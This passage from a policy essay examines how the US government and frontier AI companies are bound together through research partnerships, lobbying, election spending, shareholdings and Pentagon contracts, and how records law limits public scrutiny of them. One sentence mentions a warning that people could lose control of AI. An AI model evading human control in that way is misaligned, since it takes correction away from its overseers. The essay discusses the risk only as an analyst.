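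Anthropic made its pledge thirteen days after the D.C. Circuit let the Department of War keep calling the company a supply chain risk. The laboratories work for that department as well as for civilian agencies, so they may have to keep Anthropic's tools out of some projects while using them in others. The government appears to be excluding the company while accepting $150 million of its help, which suggests that no single office decides how much the government relies on any one supplier.

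The department has its own supercomputers, which together use about 230 megawatts, according to *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026). The largest private AI sites use around a gigawatt each, more than four times as much, according to Pham's essay. The laboratories can therefore train specialised scientific models and run other people's models, but they would struggle to replace a leading AI company's most capable one. The department also lost more than 3,500 employees in 2025 (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2025), just as it was taking on the mission.

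The department reduces the risk by requiring that anything produced for the mission be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should not depend on one maker's type of computer. A similar rule for models would let a laboratory replace one company's system with another's, but it would have to cover the instructions, tools and training data that researchers build around a model as well as the hardware.

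It is still partly undecided who will own the results. The order directs the Secretary of Energy to set policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments. The usual laboratory rules would probably cover a new battery material, with the inventor's employer owning it and the government keeping a licence, but they fit a trained model badly. If OpenAI adapts one of its models using decades of federal data, nobody can separate the company's earlier work from the public's in the new version. A licence to use that model would be of little use to the government unless it also had a copy of the weights. In their July announcements, neither the White House nor the Department of Energy explained who would keep such a model.

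Joel Thayer, the America First adviser who criticised Judge Lin's ruling, argues in Townhall (2026) that Trump should treat the $2.4 billion as a down payment and direct the mission to cure cancer before his term ends. The deadline is wildly optimistic, but the proposal raises a fair question about how much of the mission the president controls. He can set the laboratories' goals by order. The companies have not published the terms that determine whether he can redirect their credits, and his authority over the laboratories would not let him demand more once these are spent.

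### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from a trial in which a laboratory moves a working research project from one company's model to a competitor's, then publishes how long the move took and how much worse the results were. A move that takes weeks would mean the government depends on the AI industry but not on any one company, which is a much safer position than NASA's in 2025. If it takes a year, the companies have more leverage than the government's contracts suggest. Officials would need to repeat the trial regularly, since the result will change whenever one company gets well ahead.

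The government's ability to carry on if a company left would depend mainly on whether the ownership policies that the order requires let it keep and run a copy of any model the company has adapted with federal data. That right would make the Genesis Mission more like AWE, where the state already owned what it needed. Without it, the government would be closer to its position with SpaceX.

Researchers could also, without secret information, list every laboratory contract since the 1990s and count how often the department replaced the operator and how often the old operator returned as part of the new company, as the University of California did at Los Alamos. They could then check whether costs and accidents fell afterwards. In Britain, they could compare AWE's building projects since 2021 with those under Lockheed and its partners. Better results since 2021 would suggest that private operation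 was the problem. If the projects are still late, the more likely cause is that the ministry no longer has enough experts of its own, a weakness that would also affect an AI programme, whoever owned it.

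## Lobbying, shareholdings and jobs that pass between the two sides

Officials who depend on a company can still supervise it if they have good reason to. Money and career interests can weaken that reason, as in Gordon Adams's iron triangle of defence officials, contractors and legislators. AI companies now spend record amounts on lobbying, hire former officials and lend executives to the Army, and OpenAI has offered the government a stake in the company. The lobbying and campaign money has done less to make the government a partner than one might expect from its size, partly because AI companies funded both sides. Shareholdings could be a bigger problem.

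### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the US government must report their spending to Congress every quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The companies' own figures total only $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying law's.

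OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Older technology firms still spend more. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same six months, and Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI in 2025, counting every client with an interest in the subject, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

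These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), so it spent about $1 of every $8,000 in revenue on federal lobbying. That could mean lobbying achieves little, or that it achieves a lot for the money.

The filings list the subjects each company lobbied on, but not what it asked for. Anthropic listed export controls, child safety and a bill to make data centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households. OpenAI's subjects included cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could matter a good deal to the balance of power, because it might let AI companies agree to refuse sales to the military for certain uses. It might also help them present a united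 front against regulation.

Anthropic's experience suggests that lobbying gives a company limited protection. It spent about 60 percent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, yet in those months the Department of War blacklisted it and officials restricted Fable 5. In the second quarter its lobbyists met people in both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some of the spending was probably a response to the blacklisting and restrictions, so the comparison can't show that lobbying failed, but it does show that a company with plenty of access can still suffer serious setbacks.

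### Election money on both sides

AI companies' founders and investors spent much more on the 2026 congressional elections. Most of the AI-focused money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal rules. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the two networks disagree most sharply about whether a single federal rule should override state AI laws.

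Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First and barred it from spending the money on elections. This condition limits election spending less than it appears to, because the non-profit can use Anthropic's money for advocacy, which leaves more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

Of the $50.7 million that Sledge found the two networks had spent in the primaries, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was seeking a Democratic nomination for Congress in Manhattan. Public First supported him, Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost. After his defeat, OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, though he had already given it $25 million earlier in the year. As at Google in 2018,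 employees limited what their company's leaders could do.

Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed and 10 of Public First's 17. These rates are a poor measure of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. Only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. Candidates also did not always agree with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. By election day, two-thirds of voters told pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, so legislators who want to be re-elected have to take that view seriously.

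Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is wrong for the AI committees but closer to the truth for technology donors generally. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, put more than $445 million into the elections, nearly four times as much as both AI networks together. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. These donors have many interests besides AI, so nobody can say how much of the money was meant to influence AI regulation.

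Competing political spending by OpenAI's and Anthropic's backers protects the public only where the two groups disagree. They have no reason to fund opposite sides on, say, whether agencies should buy more AI. The side that wants fewer rules also has an easier job, since a federal law has to pass both houses and avoid a veto. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won 56 seats.

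### Changing sides

Critics of the arms industry worry at least as much about the jobs it gives former officials as about its donations. In 2021 GAO reported that in 2019 the 14 largest defence contractors employed 1,718 senior and procurement officials who had recently left the Defense Department, or about 120 per company. Federal law limits how soon former officials can lobby their old colleagues, but it seldom stops them from working for contractors.

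There is no official count like this for AI companies. The known moves are far fewer, but many involve senior people, and they go in both directions. General Paul Nakasone directed the NSA until early 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. Michael Kratsios served in the first Trump administration, became an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, and returned in 2025 as the president's science adviser. In Britain, the former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI, and the former prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft.

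The job moves most relevant to safety involve the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, led it when it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and she joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he became the institute's head of AI safety, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*. Christiano also warns that people could lose control of AI, so his career is hard to see as a reward for going easy on the industry.

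In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company. They would advise the Army for about 120 hours a year and keep their jobs, so unlike officials who retire to a contractor, they would hold both roles at once. The Army said it would keep them away from matters that could benefit their employers. Even if that rule stops an officer from helping to award his company a contract, he can still learn what the Army will want to buy in three years, which is worth more to a supplier than a vote on one contract.

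Researchers have measured the value of such connections in other fields. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a US senator fell by 24 percent when that senator left office. Clients were evidently paying for the lobbyists' connections as well as their expertise. But hoping for an outside job does not necessarily make officials lenient towards future employers. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, for private law firms had on the whole been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill.

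The second finding may not apply to AI testing. A financial lawyer who wins a case against one firm can impress dozens of other possible employers, and anyone can read the judgment. Someone who tests frontier models for the government has only a handful of likely employers, and the results are mostly secret. But a testing agency that refused to hire from AI companies, or forbade its staff ever to join one, would have trouble finding anyone who understood the models.

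### The shares the government already holds

The Trump administration has taken stakes in companies on very different terms. In August 2025, according to the news outlet SAN, the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for nearly 10 percent of Intel, becoming its largest shareholder. Much of this was money it already owed Intel under a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The government can buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. It got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most questions, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

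A month earlier the Pentagon had invested $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, the metals in many magnets and motors. In return it got an effective 15 percent stake and a ten-year right to buy more shares at a fixed price. The Pentagon is now the company's largest shareholder and also supports its income by guaranteeing a minimum price for its output.

The golden share in U.S. Steel, a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, gives the U.S. government a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters abroad, but pays it nothing.

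Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, but stopped after the government took a stake in the company, according to Moon. The president later boasted that the $8.9 billion stake was worth more than $60 billion. Other chief executives could reasonably conclude that giving the government shares is a good way to end a quarrel with it.

### OpenAI's 5 percent and Sanders's half

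OpenAI's offer, reported in July 2026, looks similar. The Financial Times described it as an attempt to remove political obstacles, and Moon notes that OpenAI had recently agreed to the administration's request to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company had been discussing donating a stake of between 1 and 5 percent with the White House for over a year, so the idea was not simply a reaction to that request.

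Altman wants every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a public fund like Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. Nobody has agreed, and the fund would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic had not discussed such a stake with the administration, a source told Reuters in July. On 1 October, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported the president's answer when asked if he would do so: "I might. Maybe I could do that". He ruled out nationalizing the two companies, according to Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia*. In late November he said much the same about taking a stake in Nvidia, and Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) found no sign that talks had begun.

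Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The shares would go into a fund that pays dividends and supports public needs such as housing (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The bill had not had a committee hearing by July, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves a reintroduced bill's chances of a hearing, but Trump can veto it until 2029.

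Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, think both plans are too small. They estimate that 5 percent of the six companies in Altman's plan (their list includes Microsoft and Nvidia) would be worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while the price rose 10 percent a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over the decade. They instead want a permanent fund like Norway's that would keep its capital and spend only the returns.

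### What a rule would cost its author

The most common objection to all these plans is that a government that owns part of a company will regulate it less strictly. The government's potential losses give some idea of how strong the temptation would be. The July 2026 reports valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a 5 percent stake was worth $42.6 billion. Suppose a safety rule, such as a six-month delay before each release, cut the company's value by a tenth. OpenAI's owners would lose $85.2 billion, of which the government's share would be $4.26 billion.

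A cost-benefit analysis of a rule would already count the owners' losses, including the government's. An official who also worries about the value of the government's shares counts $4.26 billion twice. To that official, a rule with a net benefit of $3 billion would seem to do more harm than good. OpenAI is now completing a funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation, which would raise the stake to $62.5 billion and the loss to $6.25 billion.

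The table uses the July valuation throughout and shows how the form of ownership changes the result.

| What the government holds | Its loss if OpenAI's value falls by a tenth | What it can make the company do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% with votes | $4.26 billion | Little, with one vote in twenty |
| 5% without votes | $4.26 billion | Nothing |
| 5% in an independent fund | $4.26 billion, which the fund bears | Depends on whether the fund may vote |
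| Golden share | Nothing | Refrain from the decisions the share covers |
| 50% with votes, as Sanders proposes | $42.6 billion | Nearly anything, if a few other shareholders agree |

Removing the voting rights from a government's shares in an AGI company doesn't reduce the temptation to regulate the company leniently, because the government would lose just as much if strict rules lowered the share price. It does stop officials from using the shares to run the company, which addresses concerns about political interference.

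An independent fund would help only if the regulators and the president had nothing to gain from its results. Norway keeps its fund's managers independent of ministers and invests the fund only abroad, so Norwegian regulators don't make the rules for the companies it invests in. Alaska invests its oil money in a wide range of other assets. An American AI fund, by contrast, would hold shares in the companies Washington regulates. Selling a tenth of those shares each year and spreading the money across other investments would gradually remove the conflict. Hill and Menke like this feature of Altman's plan least, but it may be the plan's best safeguard.

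With a golden share, the government has no money at stake but may still become reluctant to criticise the company. An official who could have blocked a release but allowed it would share the blame if the model later did harm, and so would have a motive to play the harm down.

The size of the stake also matters politically. SAN puts Sanders's fund at $7 trillion. A 10% fall in its value would be a loss of $700 billion, or about $2,000 for each American, and voters might feel that loss if the fund paid dividends. Sanders also plans to reintroduce a bill next year to suspend the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, HotNews.ro reports. He is probably one of the few politicians who would still vote for that ban once every citizen had a share in the companies.

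A stake in one company would also give the government a reason to prefer it to its competitors. If a rule moved $85 billion of business from OpenAI to Anthropic, the country might be no worse off, but the government's shares would lose $4.26 billion in value. Altman's plan for equal stakes in every company would largely remove that bias, but the government would still have a reason to favour those companies over newcomers and free models that might undercut them.

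### The interest the government has already

The government taxes company profits, so it loses money when a rule reduces them. Suppose a company's value equals all its future profits after a 21 percent federal tax. A company worth $852 billion would then have pre-tax profits worth $1,078 billion, and the tax on them would be worth about $226 billion. A rule that cut profits by a tenth would cost the government $22.6 billion in tax, over five times what it would lose on a 5 percent shareholding. Owning the shares would raise the government's financial stake in the company's pre-tax profits from 21 percent to just under 25 percent.

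OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so its taxes are distant and uncertain, while its shares have a price today. Future corporation tax brings a president little credit, but Trump has already cited the price of the Intel stake as an achievement. Tax also falls on every profitable company at the same rate, so it gives officials no reason to favour one over another. The calculation mainly shows that governments have long regulated industries they profit from, and that a 5 percent stake adds less to the financial temptation than the headlines suggest.

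Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, worries more about rescue than about regulation. He argues that a government with a large stake in AI companies would have a reason to make sure they never failed. Rescue seems the more realistic danger for a company that loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns. It would also prevent the collapse that Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders were counting on to let the public take the companies over cheaply.

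Nvidia's case suggests that a government can have a more direct conflict of interest than a public shareholding creates. In January 2026 the government began allowing certain AI chip sales to China only in return for a share of the proceeds, which Mint puts at an estimated 15 to 20 percent. Export licences are meant to keep dangerous technology away from rivals, but under this rule officials bring in money only when they approve a sale. By May they had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the chip in question.

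In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal that raised questions about Chinese espionage. Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back, but reversed itself within a week after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors, according to Lau and colleagues. Huang denies that Trump put pressure on the board. The government owned no Nvidia shares, but Sen reports that Trump held roughly 370,000 at the end of September. He gained up to $15 million on the day of the reversal, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’* (2026). Trump may well have acted, as he said, because he thinks Nvidia is vital to the contest with China. But the main federal conflict-of-interest law does not apply to presidents, so it did not require him to sell his shares or stay out of the decision. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated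 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions.

### China's one percent

The Chinese state has gained influence over technology companies by buying small, inexpensive shareholdings. Since the late 2010s, state-backed funds have bought "special management shares", usually about 1 percent, in the subsidiaries that hold these companies' Chinese licences. In April 2021 a company controlled by state bodies, including a fund of the national internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. ByteDance owns TikTok and is now one of China's largest AI developers. The buyer paid 2 million yuan, about $300,000, and got the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. It chose an official from the internet regulator. State investors have bought similar stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo, a social network, and Alibaba.

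If the subsidiary had lost a tenth of the value implied by that price, the state would have lost about $30,000, too little for any official to soften a rule over. Beijing was buying a representative inside the company who could see decisions before they were made and object to content the authorities disliked. ByteDance says Chinese law requires the holding for news and video services and that it has no effect on the company's business abroad.

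China's state shareholdings with board seats resemble the U.S. Steel golden share more than the Intel stake, since both give a government control without much income. The U.S. Steel share covers a list of decisions, and the company can insist on its right to make any others, whereas a director's influence has no such limit. Chinese companies were already obeying the censors before the state bought the shares, so it is hard to tell how much the shares changed. They may be more useful as a channel for instructions than as a source of power. A similar board seat at an American AI company would matter more, because the company starts with more freedom.

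### Whether ownership brings scrutiny

Supporters of public stakes reply that the public would watch the companies more closely if it owned part of them. Sanders argues that holding half the shares would make it easier for the government to stop AI from developing in harmful ways. The owner of half the votes can replace directors and ask for information that a regulator might have to go to court to get. Altman has called his plan "the best way to share the upside of AI", and people will plausibly accept rapid change more readily if they profit from it. The bank and car company rescues of 2008 and 2009 brought more scrutiny, because Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel to track how the money was used.

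The General Motors rescue also offers a test of whether regulators are gentler on companies the government owns. The Treasury owned about 61 percent of GM after its 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in December 2013. During that time the national road safety agency fined Toyota, GM's competitor, a record $16.4 million, but missed a fault in GM's ignition switches that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. GM began recalling those cars in February 2014, two months after the final sale. The agency had also passed up a chance to investigate the fault in 2007, when the government owned no shares, so both failures were probably due to incompetence rather than favoritism.

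Stronger evidence comes from services that governments own completely. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. The owners were mostly local governments, which are hard to punish because taxpayers pay the fines. The finding would apply to Schneier's national laboratories and to some extent to Sanders's half stake, but it is little evidence about a 5 percent stake.

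Whether a government shareholding brings the promised scrutiny also depends on its terms. The Intel stake, the administration's model for AI, came without a board seat and with a promise to support the board. The government therefore has an owner's financial interest but hardly any of an owner's ability to question management. The legitimacy of public ownership might make matters worse if it persuaded voters that someone was already monitoring the company.

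### What researchers could measure

The government now owns stakes in enough companies for researchers to test whether it favours them. They could match each of the 41 companies in the Cato Institute's count with a similar company in which the government has no stake, and compare how often agencies fined them, granted them licences or exempted them from tariffs before and after the government invested. If agencies began to treat Intel and MP Materials better but not their competitors, the conflict of interest would be real even without a bad motive. The test would work better after the government sells some of its stakes, since any favours should then fade.

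On careers, it would be useful to compare how CAISI's testers rated the models of companies they later joined with how their colleagues rated the same models. Only CAISI could currently make that comparison. A public list of who moved, in which direction and how soon could at least be compared with GAO's count.

According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill on frontier AI so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, the opposite of what Leading the Future spent its money to achieve. The votes in the new Congress of the 41 members the group helped to elect will show whether $54 million bought support, access or very little. If they vote like other members from similar districts, the money probably mattered less than its critics feared.

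## What courts, legislators, the press and insiders can see

Most of the tests in earlier sections need documents that outsiders do not have, such as a testing agency's ratings or the terms of a classified contract. People who fear fusion consider this part of the danger. They argue that a partnership is harder to scrutinise than a government programme or a company alone, because officials can classify what they know and the company can call it a trade secret. American law mostly supports this claim about the everyday running of a partnership. The claim is weaker when the partners quarrel, since each can then disclose in court or to the press what a single organisation would have kept secret.

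### Records requests

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. It generally does not cover the private organizations that agencies pay. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors sought the raw data behind a study that had linked two diabetes drugs to heart disease. Private researchers had conducted the study, and its only funding was about $15 million of federal money. The agency that paid them had the right to inspect the data and even take permanent custody of it, but had never done either. The Supreme Court held that a document becomes an agency record only once an agency has created or obtained it.

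Courts apply much the same test to contractors' files. If an AI company keeps logs of what military users ask its model, and officials could demand those logs but never do, a records request will not produce them. An agency can therefore keep a document from the public by choosing not to collect it.

*Q&A* (Blutstein 2015) describes an exception for a grant recipient under "extensive, detailed, and virtually day-to-day supervision" by the government, a condition few AI companies would meet. An agency can also use the contract to open a contractor's files to records requests. For example, the Department of Energy's rules allow requests for a laboratory operator's records if the contract makes them government property.

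Public ownership of an AGI company would not necessarily give the public access to its records, although the Freedom of Information Act covers corporations that the government controls. In 2008 a federal agency took charge of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The campaign group Judicial Watch later requested records of the companies' political donations, but in 2011 the D.C. Circuit ruled against it because nobody at the agency had read or used those records.

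Agencies may also withhold much of the information they have, under one exemption for classified information and another for trade secrets and confidential business information. For decades, according to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, courts treated business information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information again. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2019, in a case where a grocery trade association fought a request by a South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, for government data on how much each shop took in food stamps. By six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Court held that information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government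 under an assurance of privacy.

AI companies keep most technical details of their models private, and officials can promise confidentiality in a contract. A company's test results can then become confidential because both partners agreed to treat them that way. The public-records exemption for confidential business information covers only information from outside the government, so it would not protect a model the government built itself. In that respect a partnership can keep more secret than a state project could, although officials would probably classify the most interesting parts of a state project anyway.

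### Agreements outside the procurement rules

The Pentagon's 2025 deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are "other transaction" agreements, a type of contract that most procurement law does not cover. Congress created it for NASA in 1958 and extended it to the Defense Department in 1989. Officials and the company negotiate the terms from scratch, which helps the Pentagon attract firms that have never kept accounts to government standards. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the department committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them the default for one of the Pentagon's main routes for buying software.

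GAO also warns that other transaction agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* reports that, as of 2019, companies did not have to supply the cost data that ordinary defence contractors must certify, and a losing competitor usually could not ask GAO to review the award. When GAO does review an award, it publishes its decision, which often explains why the agency chose one supplier over another.

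Records law still applies to other transactions, but the U.S. Code's *Research projects* provisions add a further restriction. For five years after the Pentagon receives a company's proposal, or any business plan or technical information the company submitted in confidence, nobody can get it through a records request. Congress built the power to make prototype deals, such as the AI agreements, on this research power, so the restriction probably covers them too. It protects what a company submits while seeking an award, but not the signed terms. AI changes quickly enough that a five-year-old model would be mainly of historical interest.

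Congress requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees on these agreements every year and to put information about them in a public database, unless the Pentagon decides that national security makes this inappropriate for a particular agreement.

### Suing the partners

A lawsuit can bring out documents that a records request cannot, because each side has to give the other its relevant papers. But the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep out evidence whose release would harm national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, when the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash asked for the accident report. The judges accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report. After the Air Force declassified it, the families found that it contained a good deal about poor maintenance and little that looked secret.

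The government can also use the privilege in a suit against a private company. In 2010 the federal appeals court in San Francisco voted six to five to dismiss a case against a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly planned flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners. The case was dismissed before the company had to answer the complaint. A partnership can therefore give a company a protection that it could not claim for itself.

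The state secrets privilege can also hurt the company. In the lawsuit over the Navy's cancelled A-12 aircraft, the contractors argued that the Navy had withheld stealth technology they needed. The government replied that litigating this claim would reveal secrets, and in 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. An AI company that accused the military of misusing its model on a classified network might also find that no court could decide the claim.

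Another obstacle to constitutional claims is that the Constitution usually binds a private firm only when it acts for the state. If an AI company reads its users' conversations for its own reasons and reports what it finds to the police, courts generally treat the search as private. If officials asked the company to look, the search counts as the government's and the Fourth Amendment applies. Users seldom know whether officials asked. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was certain to do so.

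Contractors have their own defence against injury claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The case arose after a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water.

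Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) describes how the Court limited military contractors' defence against negligence suits in April 2026. In 2016, a suicide bomber who worked for the contractor Fluor wounded a soldier, Winston Hencely, on an American base in Afghanistan. Hencely sued, arguing that Fluor had supervised the bomber badly. A lower court dismissed the suit because the military was in overall command. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three, holding that a contractor shares the government's protection only when its conduct can reasonably count as the government's own. The dissenting judges warned that such cases could bring sensitive combat documents into court, though that disclosure might also make the cases useful to the public.

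Nobody can specify a large AI model's behaviour line by line, so a supplier may struggle to show that the government approved the particular fault that hurt someone. The supplier would have a better chance if officials had asked for the dangerous feature in writing. After *Hencely*, a careful company has a reason to want such a request in its contract, which the public may never see.

### One contract, from announcement to release

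Most of these rules have applied to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, the first of the four. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the June 2025 announcement that OpenAI would develop prototypes for office work and combat operations. The agreement was worth up to $200 million, with just under $2 million committed at the start. HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract data, lists the same agreement as worth up to $1,999,999, after an amendment that raised the ceiling by one dollar and extended the term to June 2027. Anyone searching the public data for large AI deals would probably miss it.

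The Congressional Research Service says that a clause giving GAO the right to examine a company's records is generally required only when government payments exceed $5 million. OpenAI's agreement would need this clause at its announced value but not at its listed value.

The July 2025 announcement of all four agreements added little. The military news site Task & Purpose noted that the press release named purposes such as "DoD use cases" without explaining them. On 28 February 2026, the day after signing the expansion to classified networks, OpenAI published the clauses it considered relevant. The public therefore had a few official sentences and one party's selection of clauses.

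Much more came out in September, when the news site The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages of contract documents it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents show that the companies do more than supply software. The Pentagon may brief all four on military operations, threats and its plans for adopting AI, and the companies comment on its AI strategy and run simulated crises with its staff. Google is also to brief the military on how adversaries use AI. An amendment of 27 February allows OpenAI's engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in the field. In effect, the suppliers are advising their customer on what to buy, a role that was not disclosed in the announcements.

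Even released documents can leave it unclear what a contract says. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found a version of the contract that obliged OpenAI to work on "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". Both sides signed another document on 6 February, in which OpenAI agreed to a contract with the same version number. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed contract, but hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, he told them to disregard his confirmation. OpenAI says that the text was a draft and that it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says that no active contract contains it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

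Neither partner would show reporters the final version. OpenAI may well be telling the truth, since companies sometimes strike out clauses and records offices sometimes make mistakes. But the department at least asked for a model that seldom refuses, weeks before its break with Anthropic, and none of the partners had mentioned the request in public.

The redactions cover the most important parts of the documents. In the February amendment, the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section and the new text about Mission Models. The documents released so far for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. The government cited both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality to justify redacting other new work. In early September The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network agreements. MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies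 for classified work* reports that the Pentagon has since made such deals with seven AI companies, so there are now far more of these documents than anyone has requested.

It took almost fifteen months and a lawsuit to learn this much about a contract that the Pentagon had itself announced. Other requesters have similar trouble. In *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064*, the reporter Cox asked for a Scale AI defence contract after the Navy had sent him to another office. An answer was due in January 2025, but the estimated completion date was in late April. In September 2026 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices, including the national cyber director's and the bureau that controls exports, to obtain rules that it says the government is already applying (*Complaint*, 2026).

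### What the partners reveal themselves

Listed companies such as Alphabet must tell investors about anything important to their business, and defenders of partnerships can point out that a state project would never have to. But Alphabet would not need to disclose a $200 million agreement, which is well under a tenth of one percent of its yearly revenue. Securities rules also keep classified information out of public filings. The head of a national security agency can excuse a cooperating company, in writing, from some of its accounting duties, and in 2006 President Bush gave the director of national intelligence the same power.

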